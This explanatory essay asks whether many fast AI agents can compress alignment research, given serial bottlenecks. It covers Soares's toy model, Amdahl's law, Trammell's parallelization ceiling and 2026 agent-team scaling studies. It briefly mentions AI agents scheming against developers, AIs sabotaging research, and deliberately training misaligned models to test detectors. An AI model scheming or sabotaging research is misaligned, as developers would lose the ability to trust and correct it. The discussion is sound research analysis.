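# Calendar time and parallel AI labor as limits on alignment research

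## What serial time and parallel labor mean

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes running experiments, such as testing whether a model lies to its user, building tools to read the internal workings of a neural network, and developing theories of what a goal is and how a machine comes to have one. Few people do this work. According to Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025, while most AI research went into making systems faster, smarter and cheaper.

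The leading AI companies expect to make up the shortfall by giving alignment research to AI agents. Researchers disagree about whether this can work in a short time. Some think a very large number of fast AI researchers could do decades of work in months. Others think important parts of the work have to be done in sequence, so extra workers cannot speed those parts up.

### The plan to automate alignment research

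OpenAI made the plan a company goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and a four-year deadline for solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It would test that system by searching for problems in its behavior and internal workings, and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them, then run the system on vast amounts of computing power. The team later collapsed. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, now heads alignment science at Anthropic and still thinks the approach can succeed.

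In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because human researchers are slow and scarce, and will not have enough time if AI begins to speed up its own development. He therefore aims at what Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product): AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He reasons that anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have far faster help with the remaining work. He also notes that the plan could fail if people can't tell good research from bad, if the AIs sabotage the research, or if there is too little time even with a working system.

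*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) schematically treats AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on alignment techniques for Agent N+1, and humans delegate more of the research as N grows. Each round should end in an overall safety assessment, here a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The first agent has to be trustworthy already, because it supplies the evidence about the second, which supplies the evidence about the third, and so on. So even a plan that relies on enormous amounts of parallel labor has steps that must happen in order, because nobody can use Agent 2's research on Agent 3 until Agent 2 exists and has passed its own assessment.

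Parts of the plan already work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each of the ten failures has a public benchmark, so the agents could use a score to check whether a fix had worked, and much of alignment research has no such score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also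 do alignment research, but says it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

Others doubt that there will be enough time. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving in 2027 and knows of no plan that would make that likely to go well. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything and think much faster, and he wants developers to slow down now. The automation plan would put these same agents to work, so the time would run out as the labor became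 available.

### Calendar time, labor and the critical path

Suppose a landlord hires painters for ten rooms. Each room needs a coat of primer, which takes one painter a day, then a day to dry, then a top coat, which takes one painter another day. The job takes 20 painter-days of labor. One painter finishes in 20 days, because the first rooms dry while he primes the others. Ten painters finish in three days.

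Calendar time is the time that passes in the world, which is 20 days in the first case and three in the second. The labor is the same in both. Researchers measure their own labor in researcher-years, or person-years. One researcher-year is one person's work for one year, so a hundred people working for a year do a hundred researcher-years of labor in one year of calendar time.

Painting the ten rooms is parallel work, which many workers can divide among themselves and combine at the end. Within any one room, the primer, drying and top coat are serial work, because each step has to wait for the previous one however many workers there are. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, and it sets the shortest possible duration, which here is three days. A crowd of painters might prime a room in an hour, but the primer would still take a day to dry. Amdahl's law describes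 this kind of limit in computing. To finish in less than three days, the landlord needs a faster-drying primer.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, applied this distinction to capabilities research, which is research on making AI systems able to do more. He kept hearing people defend their capabilities work as good on balance because it advanced alignment further than it advanced capabilities. Soares thought such work mostly does harm, and he gave a simplified model to show why.

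Suppose that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares says it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people cannot shorten any of them.

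If the four chains run side by side, they all end after 25 years, which is the critical path of the whole project. (Running them one after another would take 100 years, but Soares's conclusion needs them side by side.) The parallel work easily fits within this period, since 36 people working for 25 years supply 900 person-years. Forty people could therefore finish everything in 25 years, and even a team of 40,000 would take just as long.

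Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare, and a piece of research would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work at once but bring AGI two years closer. Soares calls accepting this trade a "death sentence". Only 24 years would remain, and the serial chains would still take 25 because finishing the parallel work doesn't shorten them. If AGI were 40 years away, the same trade would still leave enough time. The argument therefore matters most when the time left is close to the length of the longest chain. Soares believes it is that short or shorter. He expects "a handful of years if we're lucky" once an early form of AGI exists.

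Soares also wrote an imaginary conversation with a capabilities researcher, whom he labels "uncharacteristically conscientious" and bases loosely on arguments he has heard. The researcher argues that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study yet, so he makes alignment research possible by building one and being willing to stop at the brink. Soares replies that little time will remain at the brink because several groups will make the same discoveries, companies will have published the key insights before they think of secrecy, security will be poor, and excited people will press on regardless. The researcher grants that there may be few calendar years left but expects many more researcher-years. He thinks the best minds of the day will want to work on a misaligned system that is in front of them, and that funding will increase as a result.

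Soares accepts this for the sake of argument but says the plan still fails, because it assumes that alignment needs little serial work. He doubts that work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry can happen without a researcher withdrawing for some years to rework the concepts. In his reading of history, fields often advance by training a new generation in a flawed framework, until some of its members know enough to see the flaw and are young enough to replace the framework. If alignment needs three such rounds, they will not fit in five years, however many people join.

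As a rule of thumb, he therefore considers work more parallel the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, since many people can make observations at once, and more serial the more it needs a good theory or the right concepts. His clearest example of parallel work is many researchers studying the "psychology" of an existing AI whose workings are fairly legible. He places much current alignment research somewhere in between.

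*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field in nearly the same place as Soares, but for a different reason. Empirical research, which means running experiments toward a given aim, suits current AI agents well and needs almost the same skills as automated capabilities research. Conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because researchers have few signs of whether they are making progress. A third category, direct work on making a particular system more aligned, is closer to engineering. Soares's theoretical work is slow because its steps depend on one another, whereas Cotton-Barratt's conceptual research is hard to delegate because its results are hard to check. These problems need different remedies, since a faster thinker might finish the steps sooner and still leave everyone unsure whether the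 conclusion is right.

Soares says his real picture is more complex than the model, and he does not defend its particular numbers. Nobody has measured the split between 900 and 100. He also treats the length of a chain as fixed, whatever tools the researchers have and however fast they think. He supports this with the history of human science, where a change of framework could take a career or a generation (he considers 25 years quick), but it is not obvious how much of that slowness came from the problems and how much from the people. The chains in the model can start today, which his imaginary opponent denies. If some steps require studying a more advanced AI, they cannot begin until that AI exists, so an earlier AGI would also let them start sooner. The model has no partial success either. A chain that is 24 years along counts for nothing, whereas the automation plan depends on understanding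 that is far from complete but good enough to make one modest system safe and useful.

### The case that a year can hold decades of work

Soares's opponent was counting on people, but the argument is stronger with AI agents, because they can be fast as well as numerous. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* assumes that a developer trains a language model for a year on a quarter of all the GPUs and TPUs (the chips used for AI) that existed when the post appeared. It also assumes that 100 tokens (fragments of words) of the model's output safely advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. The developer could then run enough copies on its training hardware to produce about 20 million tokens a second. Each month of lead over competitors would let it do as much alignment work as 15,000 human researchers could do in 15 months.

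That is close to 19,000 person-years in a month, or nearly 19 times all the labor in Soares's model. Most of it would be useless for his four chains, which depend on how fast each agent thinks. If an agent gets through 15 months of thought in one month, a 25-year chain of pure thinking takes 20 months. That speed depends on the post's guess that ten streams of text, running at once, can share the thinking of one researcher. If the 100 tokens had to come one after another, the speed would fall tenfold and the chain would take almost 17 years, with the total labor unchanged.

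Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a similar scenario in capabilities research. Thirty digital copies replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, for a 900-fold rise in cognitive labor. Only the faster thinking shortens a chain of steps that must be done in order. The interviewees expected computing power for experiments to become the likely bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often means running tests that need a lot of it.

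Agents might also waste less effort than a human crowd of the same size. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. The strongest version of this argument is that many AI workers, each thinking many times faster than a person and with little of the friction that slows large human teams, could do decades of research in one calendar year. Trammell does not go that far. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is always finite, and a training run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening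 a single run takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

How much AI labor can shorten alignment research therefore depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Faster AI researchers shorten the thinking, but not a training run or a committee meeting. It also matters how much each additional researcher contributes before the gains stop. Someone must first find the right concepts, and Soares argues that strong researchers do not "stack" at this stage because each pushes in a new direction. Experiments come next, and some cannot be designed until others have reported. Then somebody has to check the result, and the people responsible have to understand it well enough to decide. If AI agents did the research, those people will also want a track record of how the agents' earlier results turned out, which takes time to accumulate. Even an accepted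 result reaches developers and regulators only after a lag. Whether capabilities research faces the same delays affects who gains from faster research and whether AI labor makes extra calendar time more or less valuable.

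## What extra researchers add, and where the gains stop

A developer that wants more alignment research from AI can run more copies of an agent, make each copy think faster, or use a model with better judgement, which chooses better questions and makes fewer mistakes. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring all three at once. Multiplying them into a single quantity of labor, as in the 900-fold scenario, may be misleading.

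Extra AI copies, faster thinking and better judgement have different effects on how long a project takes. Only extra copies are parallel labor in the strict sense. Faster thinking also shortens chains of steps that must be done in order, and better judgement can remove steps from those chains, because a researcher who sees early that an approach will fail does not spend two years on it.

### Copies, speed and judgement

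Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the basic argument about copies in 1967, when engineers were debating how much faster a machine with many processors could run. Suppose a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, and N equally fast workers can divide the rest evenly. Compared with one worker, they finish the job faster by a factor of

S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a tenth of the job is serial, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. The maximum speedup is 1/s, where s is the serial fraction, so here it is 10. Replacing the hundred workers with a million would increase the speed by only about 9%. Soares's toy project has a maximum speedup of 40, because it would take one person 1,000 years and no team can finish it in under 25.

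Faster thinking gets around part of this limit. Take one of the 25-year chains, and suppose that an AI researcher thinks k times as fast as a human. Suppose also that a share h of the 25 years goes to waiting for people or machines, which take as long as before. The chain then takes

T = 25(h + (1 − h)/k) years.

With k = 10 and h = 0.2, the researcher still waits five years but does the other 20 years of work in two, so the chain takes seven years. This is Amdahl's law again with speed in place of the number of workers, and it has the same kind of ceiling. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need the five years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured h for alignment research, and the result depends heavily on it:

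| Share of the chain spent waiting (h) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 5.2 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 13.8 years | 12.6 years | 12.5 years |

The earlier calculation, in which an agent that thinks 15 times as fast finishes such a chain in 20 months, assumed no waiting. With h = 0.2, the same agent would need more than six years.

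One rough figure for how much an AI researcher waits today comes from *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), in which an agent spent several weeks designing and testing neural networks. The agent spent about 90% of that time queuing for computers or waiting for training runs to end, so an agent that thought infinitely fast would have finished only about a tenth sooner. This was a single run, and more chips would have shortened the queue. The 90% is also higher than h would be, because h is the share of time spent waiting when a human does the thinking, and humans take longer to think.

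Judgement is harder to put into a formula. Economists often add up research effort as one total, so that enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do, and doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing too little of another. Even unlimited AI labor then raises research output only up to a ceiling, which depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. Given Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks replace one another, the ceiling is about six times what the human staff could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. So when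 AI can do only half the tasks, a model that can do more of them would help much more than another million copies. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could limit research sooner.

In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same AI model could therefore transform software design but do much less for drug development.

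### The loss from duplicated effort

Amdahl's law assumes that workers divide the parallel part perfectly and never get in each other's way. Software managers learned long ago that this is untrue. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. This became known as Brooks's law.

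Economists who study growth use a milder version, in which extra researchers always help but help less and less. They commonly write the speed of technological progress as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and a low value means that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. The exponent λ, which economists call the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, lies between 0 and 1 and describes the loss from duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

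The published values of λ are weak evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for the whole economy, but warns that λ is hard to estimate because the data do not separate duplicated effort from ideas getting harder to find. In the model, technology grows over the long run at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. The paper's values, λ = 0.75 and 1 − φ = 2.4, make this ratio 0.31. So do λ = 0.5 and 1 − φ = 1.6, which means that data from a century of steady growth could not distinguish the two pairs. But if AI suddenly multiplied the number of researchers by a hundred, progress would at first be 32 times as fast with the higher λ and ten times as fast with the lower one. Tadepalli has the same problem, and can estimate λ only in combination with his other parameters.

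λ may also change as the number of researchers grows. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could take the tasks that are easiest to share first, so that each later arrival would add less than the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this possibility and credits it to Trammell. Its own calculation keeps λ at 3/4 and finds that a decade of rapid growth in AI research could bring over 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate. That result uses an assumed value for numbers of researchers far beyond anything in the historical record.

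### Trammell's case for a ceiling

Even with a small λ, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Forecasts of runaway AI progress often rely on an equation of this kind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks the equation is implausible for such large increases in research effort.

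Trammell contrasts production with research. A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much, because it can do everything twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since everyone can already use the first team's idea. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Today's engineers could not do this in ten minutes, however many joined the effort, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

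Trammell calls such tools, together with ways of organizing researchers, parallelization technology. If R is the number of researchers and P is the number that current parallelization technology can keep usefully busy, the effective number is the smaller of R and P. If P is 10,000, going from 10,000 agents to a million gains nothing until someone raises P. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger problem, which may be why economists could ignore P. Automation could raise R so quickly that P becomes the tighter limit.

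The outcome depends on how fast P grows in a feedback loop where AI researchers find better algorithms that let the same chips run more AI researchers. If P grows at least as fast as the research input, it never limits progress, and the usual forecast of an explosion is unchanged. If P grows more slowly than the research input but faster than the general level of technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it speed up forever. Trammell does not say which of these he expects, and he says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

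Alignment research gets its AI workers from this loop but adds much less to it than capabilities research does. Its prospects over a few years therefore depend more on the size of P for the problems alignment researchers face than on whether the loop explodes.

One of the two reasons Trammell gives for why P is finite is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations have to wait for others. A company can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing all of them would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to learn from some runs before they choose the next ones.

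The need to coordinate also limits what extra researchers add. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their findings. Copies of one model are badly suited to part of this because they share its biases. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

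He also expects AI teams to do better than human ones for reasons besides shared knowledge and the quick onboarding of new copies. AI models will presumably not leave a company to found a competitor. Neural networks are also much easier to change than brains, so fine-tuning and continual learning (in which a model keeps learning as it works) should eventually let a developer build AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than people do. At present, though, copies are easy to coordinate because they are alike, which also gives them the same blind spots, and training them to differ may make them somewhat harder to coordinate.

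### What happens when researchers add agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Several groups published similar experiments in 2026.

The simplest method is to run many copies that never communicate and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using a fairly small model on 12 tasks that included writing fast code for graphics chips, formalizing mathematical proofs and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent had 12 hours and a program that scored its attempts. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that a hundred achieved.

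If scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and spread σ, the best of N attempts scores about μ + σ√(2 ln N) when N is large. The square root of a logarithm grows so slowly that a million copies would gain less than twice as much from luck as a hundred. The gain is also proportional to the spread, so extra copies of a consistent model add less. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, scored high on these tasks but varied little from one run to the next, so running it again added little.

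Letting the agents talk to each other helped up to a point. Wang and colleagues put agents into teams of ten that shared a forum, and the best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of a hundred lone agents. But on all four tasks where they tried a single team of 100, it scored lower than both ten teams of ten and a team of 64. They attribute the drop to agents copying each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. The larger team sizes had only one to five runs each, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. The drop may therefore partly reflect a poor forum, which in Trammell's terms is a shortage of parallelization technology that better software could fix.

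In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found no such drop. They asked groups of GPT-5.6-sol agents to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours, with no central manager and a shared record of who was working on what. On the five hardest programs in their benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a tool that converts documents between formats, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points.

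The pandoc runs also give a rough estimate of λ. Eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 128 agents at 30. Sixteen times as many agents took a third of the time, which corresponds to λ of about 0.4. Zhan and colleagues do not calculate this, and the estimate is imprecise because it comes from one program with checkpoints half an hour apart. But it is more direct than the economic estimates, because every group worked on the same problem, which did not get harder over time.

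The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A document converter has many parts that separate workers can write, and each part lets the converter pass more tests. Most of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' study ask for one best solution, such as the fastest version of a short program, so agents who agree too early have nothing else to work on. Alignment research contains both kinds of task. Running a hundred known tests on a new model is like building a converter, while looking for one explanation of why a training method fails is more like searching for a single best solution.

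Coordination also takes time away from the work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained a model to run small organizations in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. On long tasks, the agents spent 12% of their working time coordinating when there was one specialist and 30% when there were eight. If every agent had to keep in touch with every other, as in Brooks's explanation, the 12% for two agents (the CEO and one specialist) would imply 96% for nine. If they reported through a chain of command, it would imply about 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the chain-of-command estimate, and hierarchies did develop during training, with some specialists becoming leads.

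By the paper's calculation, teams of eight specialists reached about the same average score as one agent that used as many tokens, in a third of the time. Under Amdahl's law, a threefold speedup from nine agents implies that about a quarter of the work was serial or lost to coordination, and that adding more agents could make the work at most about four times as fast. The threefold speedup is an average over 12 benchmarks, and the serial or lost share would differ by type of work. The teams helped most on knowledge work that agents could divide and did not help on the coding benchmarks.

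Zarov and colleagues also measured how output grows with the number of specialists, N, using lines of code as a proxy. Output grew as N^0.41, so doubling the specialists gave about a third more code. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where many different approaches can work, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. They warn that N leaves out the CEO, so output exactly proportional to the size of the whole team would give an exponent of about 0.73. Output on open-ended tasks may therefore fall only slightly short of proportional growth. This is encouraging for alignment research, much of which is open-ended, but a team can write twice as much code without learning anything more.

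Changing how the agents worked together shifted some of these limits. The *Avalon-M1* setup, with its CEO and message board, raised the trained model's scores on most benchmarks but lowered the scores of two models not trained in it on 12 of 16 benchmarks each. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with shared experience and specialized roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents exploring independently. When Wang and colleagues added a manager who assigned work to agents that never heard from each other, those teams did worse on three tasks than both teams without a manager and lone agents. Parallelization technology thus already improves through training and better organization, but nobody has measured whether it improves as fast as the number of agents grows. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group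 that produced its final Navier–Stokes proof. A company can therefore run that many agents on one problem, but without a smaller group for comparison, we can't tell how many were needed.

Extra time for each agent did not help much either. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12, while pairing two agents for six hours, which uses the same 12 agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget on one task, and teams did better when their agents discarded their old sessions from time to time. Agents that stop making progress after a few hours can't yet use a long stretch of calendar time well. The problems may still need one, since a person who kept starting afresh would never finish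 a 25-year chain of work either.

The results closest to research are the least encouraging. When the same four agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, which is nearly the problem Trammell suggested, they did no better than one agent. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for the score that N AI research agents reach in t hours. The formula uses the logarithms of N and t and keeps the score from passing 100, so each doubling of a large group adds less than the one before. The formula was required to level off before it was fitted, so it describes diminishing returns but doesn't prove them. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports a large drop in the time needed to find a good way of training robots when more agents worked in parallel, but each new agent came with its own robot, so the experiments grew along with the labor.

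Nearly all of these tasks have a score that a program can compute, so a hundred agents can try a hundred things and keep the best. Wang and colleagues note that without such a score, picking the best team would itself be a problem. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) tested an earlier stage of research by having one, three, five or seven agents look for gaps in existing research on ten topics. The best gap they found was rated 4.10 with one agent and 4.00 with seven, and average quality was highest with three. Larger groups kept fewer gaps because they kept only those that enough agents supported, so a gap that only one agent noticed would probably have been dropped, even if it was the right one.

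## Finding the right concepts

An AI company can already measure whether a model flatters its users. Nobody has a settled account of what it means for a machine to have a goal, or of how to tell which goal a round of training has produced. Soares thinks researchers need such an account before they can reliably point a very capable system at a task, and that finding it is serial work. His argument has three premises:

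1. Alignment research does not yet have the right framework, meaning the basic concepts in which to state its problems.
2. A framework comes either from one researcher who thinks about a subject for years, or from successive generations, each of which learns a flawed framework well enough to replace it.
3. Extra researchers speed up neither process.

If all three are true, this stage takes at least as long as one person needs for immersion, or as long as a field needs to train its next generation.

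In 2023 Soares put the third premise in terms of "stacking". Workers stack if two of them can solve a problem in clearly less time than one. It seemed to him that the strongest alignment researchers don't stack, because a second one usually starts a new direction and doesn't speed up the first. Hiring ten of them would then produce ten separate attempts, each taking as long as before. He presented this as an impression, and it is one person's view of a very small field.

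### How earlier frameworks came about

General relativity, the first of Soares's examples of a long retreat, did take years. Einstein had the central idea, that a person in free fall feels no gravity, in 1907, and presented the finished equations in November 1915. But he had help from a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, with whom he learned from 1912 to use the geometry the theory needed, a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had created in the 1850s. David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and was close to the same equations by November. Einstein might have finished years earlier if a colleague had shown him the right geometry in 1908.

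Soares's other example, Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, took about twelve years, from 1958 to 1970, at an institute near Paris. Grothendieck supplied the vision, members of his seminar worked out many of the details, and Jean Dieudonné wrote much of the main treatise. Their work could be combined because the others accepted Grothendieck's direction.

Soares thinks quantum physics is one of the fields that advanced through new generations of researchers. Physicists worked with a patched-up theory for 25 years after Max Planck's first paper in 1900, then replaced it between 1925 and 1927. Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac were both 23 when they made their breakthroughs, which fits this view, although Erwin Schrödinger was 38. Heisenberg made his during a retreat to the island of Helgoland that lasted less than two weeks. Part of the 25 years went into measurements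 that the new theory had to explain, and part into waiting for people to grow up and learn physics. AI agents could skip that wait, since a new copy starts with all of its model's knowledge. But developers train each new model largely on the existing literature, so a new generation of models may inherit the flawed framework without bringing a newcomer's perspective.

These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember frameworks by the name of one founder. Newton and Leibniz both found calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both found natural selection. When two people reach an idea independently, the timing probably depended a lot on earlier results they both needed, and a larger field is more likely to include someone ready for the next step. Soares himself relies on this pattern when he predicts that several groups will reach the key insights for AGI at about the same time.

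### Running many attempts at once

An online discussion in 2023 accepted Soares's claim for the sake of argument and asked how theorists could parallelize the work anyway. Some of the answers would speed up the work without dividing it among more theorists. A funder could relieve the best theorists of every other task, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and could pay experts and on-call tutors to answer questions that a theorist would otherwise spend days researching. Grossmann did roughly this for Einstein. One participant hoped that AI models could do some of it too.

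He also proposed small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager. He would start a hundred or a thousand teams and expect perhaps 1% to succeed. If each team has an independent 1% chance, a hundred teams have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand teams are almost certain of one.

Running many attempts in parallel can also shorten the wait. Soares's toy model assumes that every chain takes exactly 25 years, but nobody knows in advance how long a conceptual problem will take. Suppose instead that each attempt takes five years plus a random, exponentially distributed period that averages 20 years. One attempt then takes 25 years on average. If ten independent attempts start together, the first finishes after seven years on average, and if a hundred do, after 5.2 years. The wait cannot fall below five years, however many attempts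 there are.

People who favor this approach often believe that research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results are worth far more than all the rest. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N attempts grows only about as fast as the square root of log N, as with teams of coding agents. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, it grows as N^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, a hundred times as many attempts give a best result ten times as good. So extra attempts may be worth much more in the search for concepts than in tuning a program.

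All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model are far from independent because they share its biases. Somebody must also recognize the successful attempt, which is difficult in a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success.

The same participant offered an explanation for why researchers fail to stack. Based on his time in academia, he estimated that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers see a new problem in a similar way and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He wasn't surprised that about ten newcomers had joined the field without finding such a match. Ten people form only 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, of which between 5 and 25 would be good matches at his odds. If he is right, the failure to stack comes partly from the field's small size, and Soares's impression is a poor guide to a field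 of thousands.

### Whether the framework has to come first

A reader of Soares's 2022 argument objected that all his examples come from theory, which is more serial than almost any other human activity. Engineering speeds up with more resources, as it does in wartime. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years. It employed more than 100,000 people and pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work.

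Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody does, the field can put enormous numbers of engineers to work implementing the idea and gradually improving it. The Manhattan Project fits this reply too. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, so the engineers of 1942 knew what they were trying to build. Before 1938, another 100,000 workers would have had little to do. But fission came out of laboratory work that surprised the theorists, and more laboratories might have found it sooner.

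Others think a complete theory is unnecessary. They want a craft of alignment, meaning a set of methods that work on present and near-future systems even if nobody fully understands why. Researchers could then use aligned systems to extend the craft before the next systems arrive. One commenter called this "alignment escape velocity" and noted that the craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities, which would probably require developers to agree not to build AI they can't yet align.

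The disagreement is about whether practical alignment methods would keep working, since Soares's side doesn't demand provable or perfect alignment. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point generalize much further than the training that made it behave well, and that methods developed on weaker systems would then fail. Chen and colleagues found that agents can already improve methods for fixing known failures in today's models, but those experiments don't test this kind of jump in abilities.

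Research on the inner workings of neural networks may involve both sequential and parallel work. A commenter suggested that researchers have to work out in sequence how to interpret a transformer, the standard design for language models, before many people can apply the method. He also noted that people can't interpret the learned filters of small networks trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly make sense of those in larger networks trained on ordinary photographs. This supports the imaginary capabilities researcher's point that some steps have to wait for a more advanced system.

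### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence that AI can shorten long theoretical work comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. His timeline, as described in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), runs from October to 16 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running several independent checkers and confirming that it proved the standard version of the claim.

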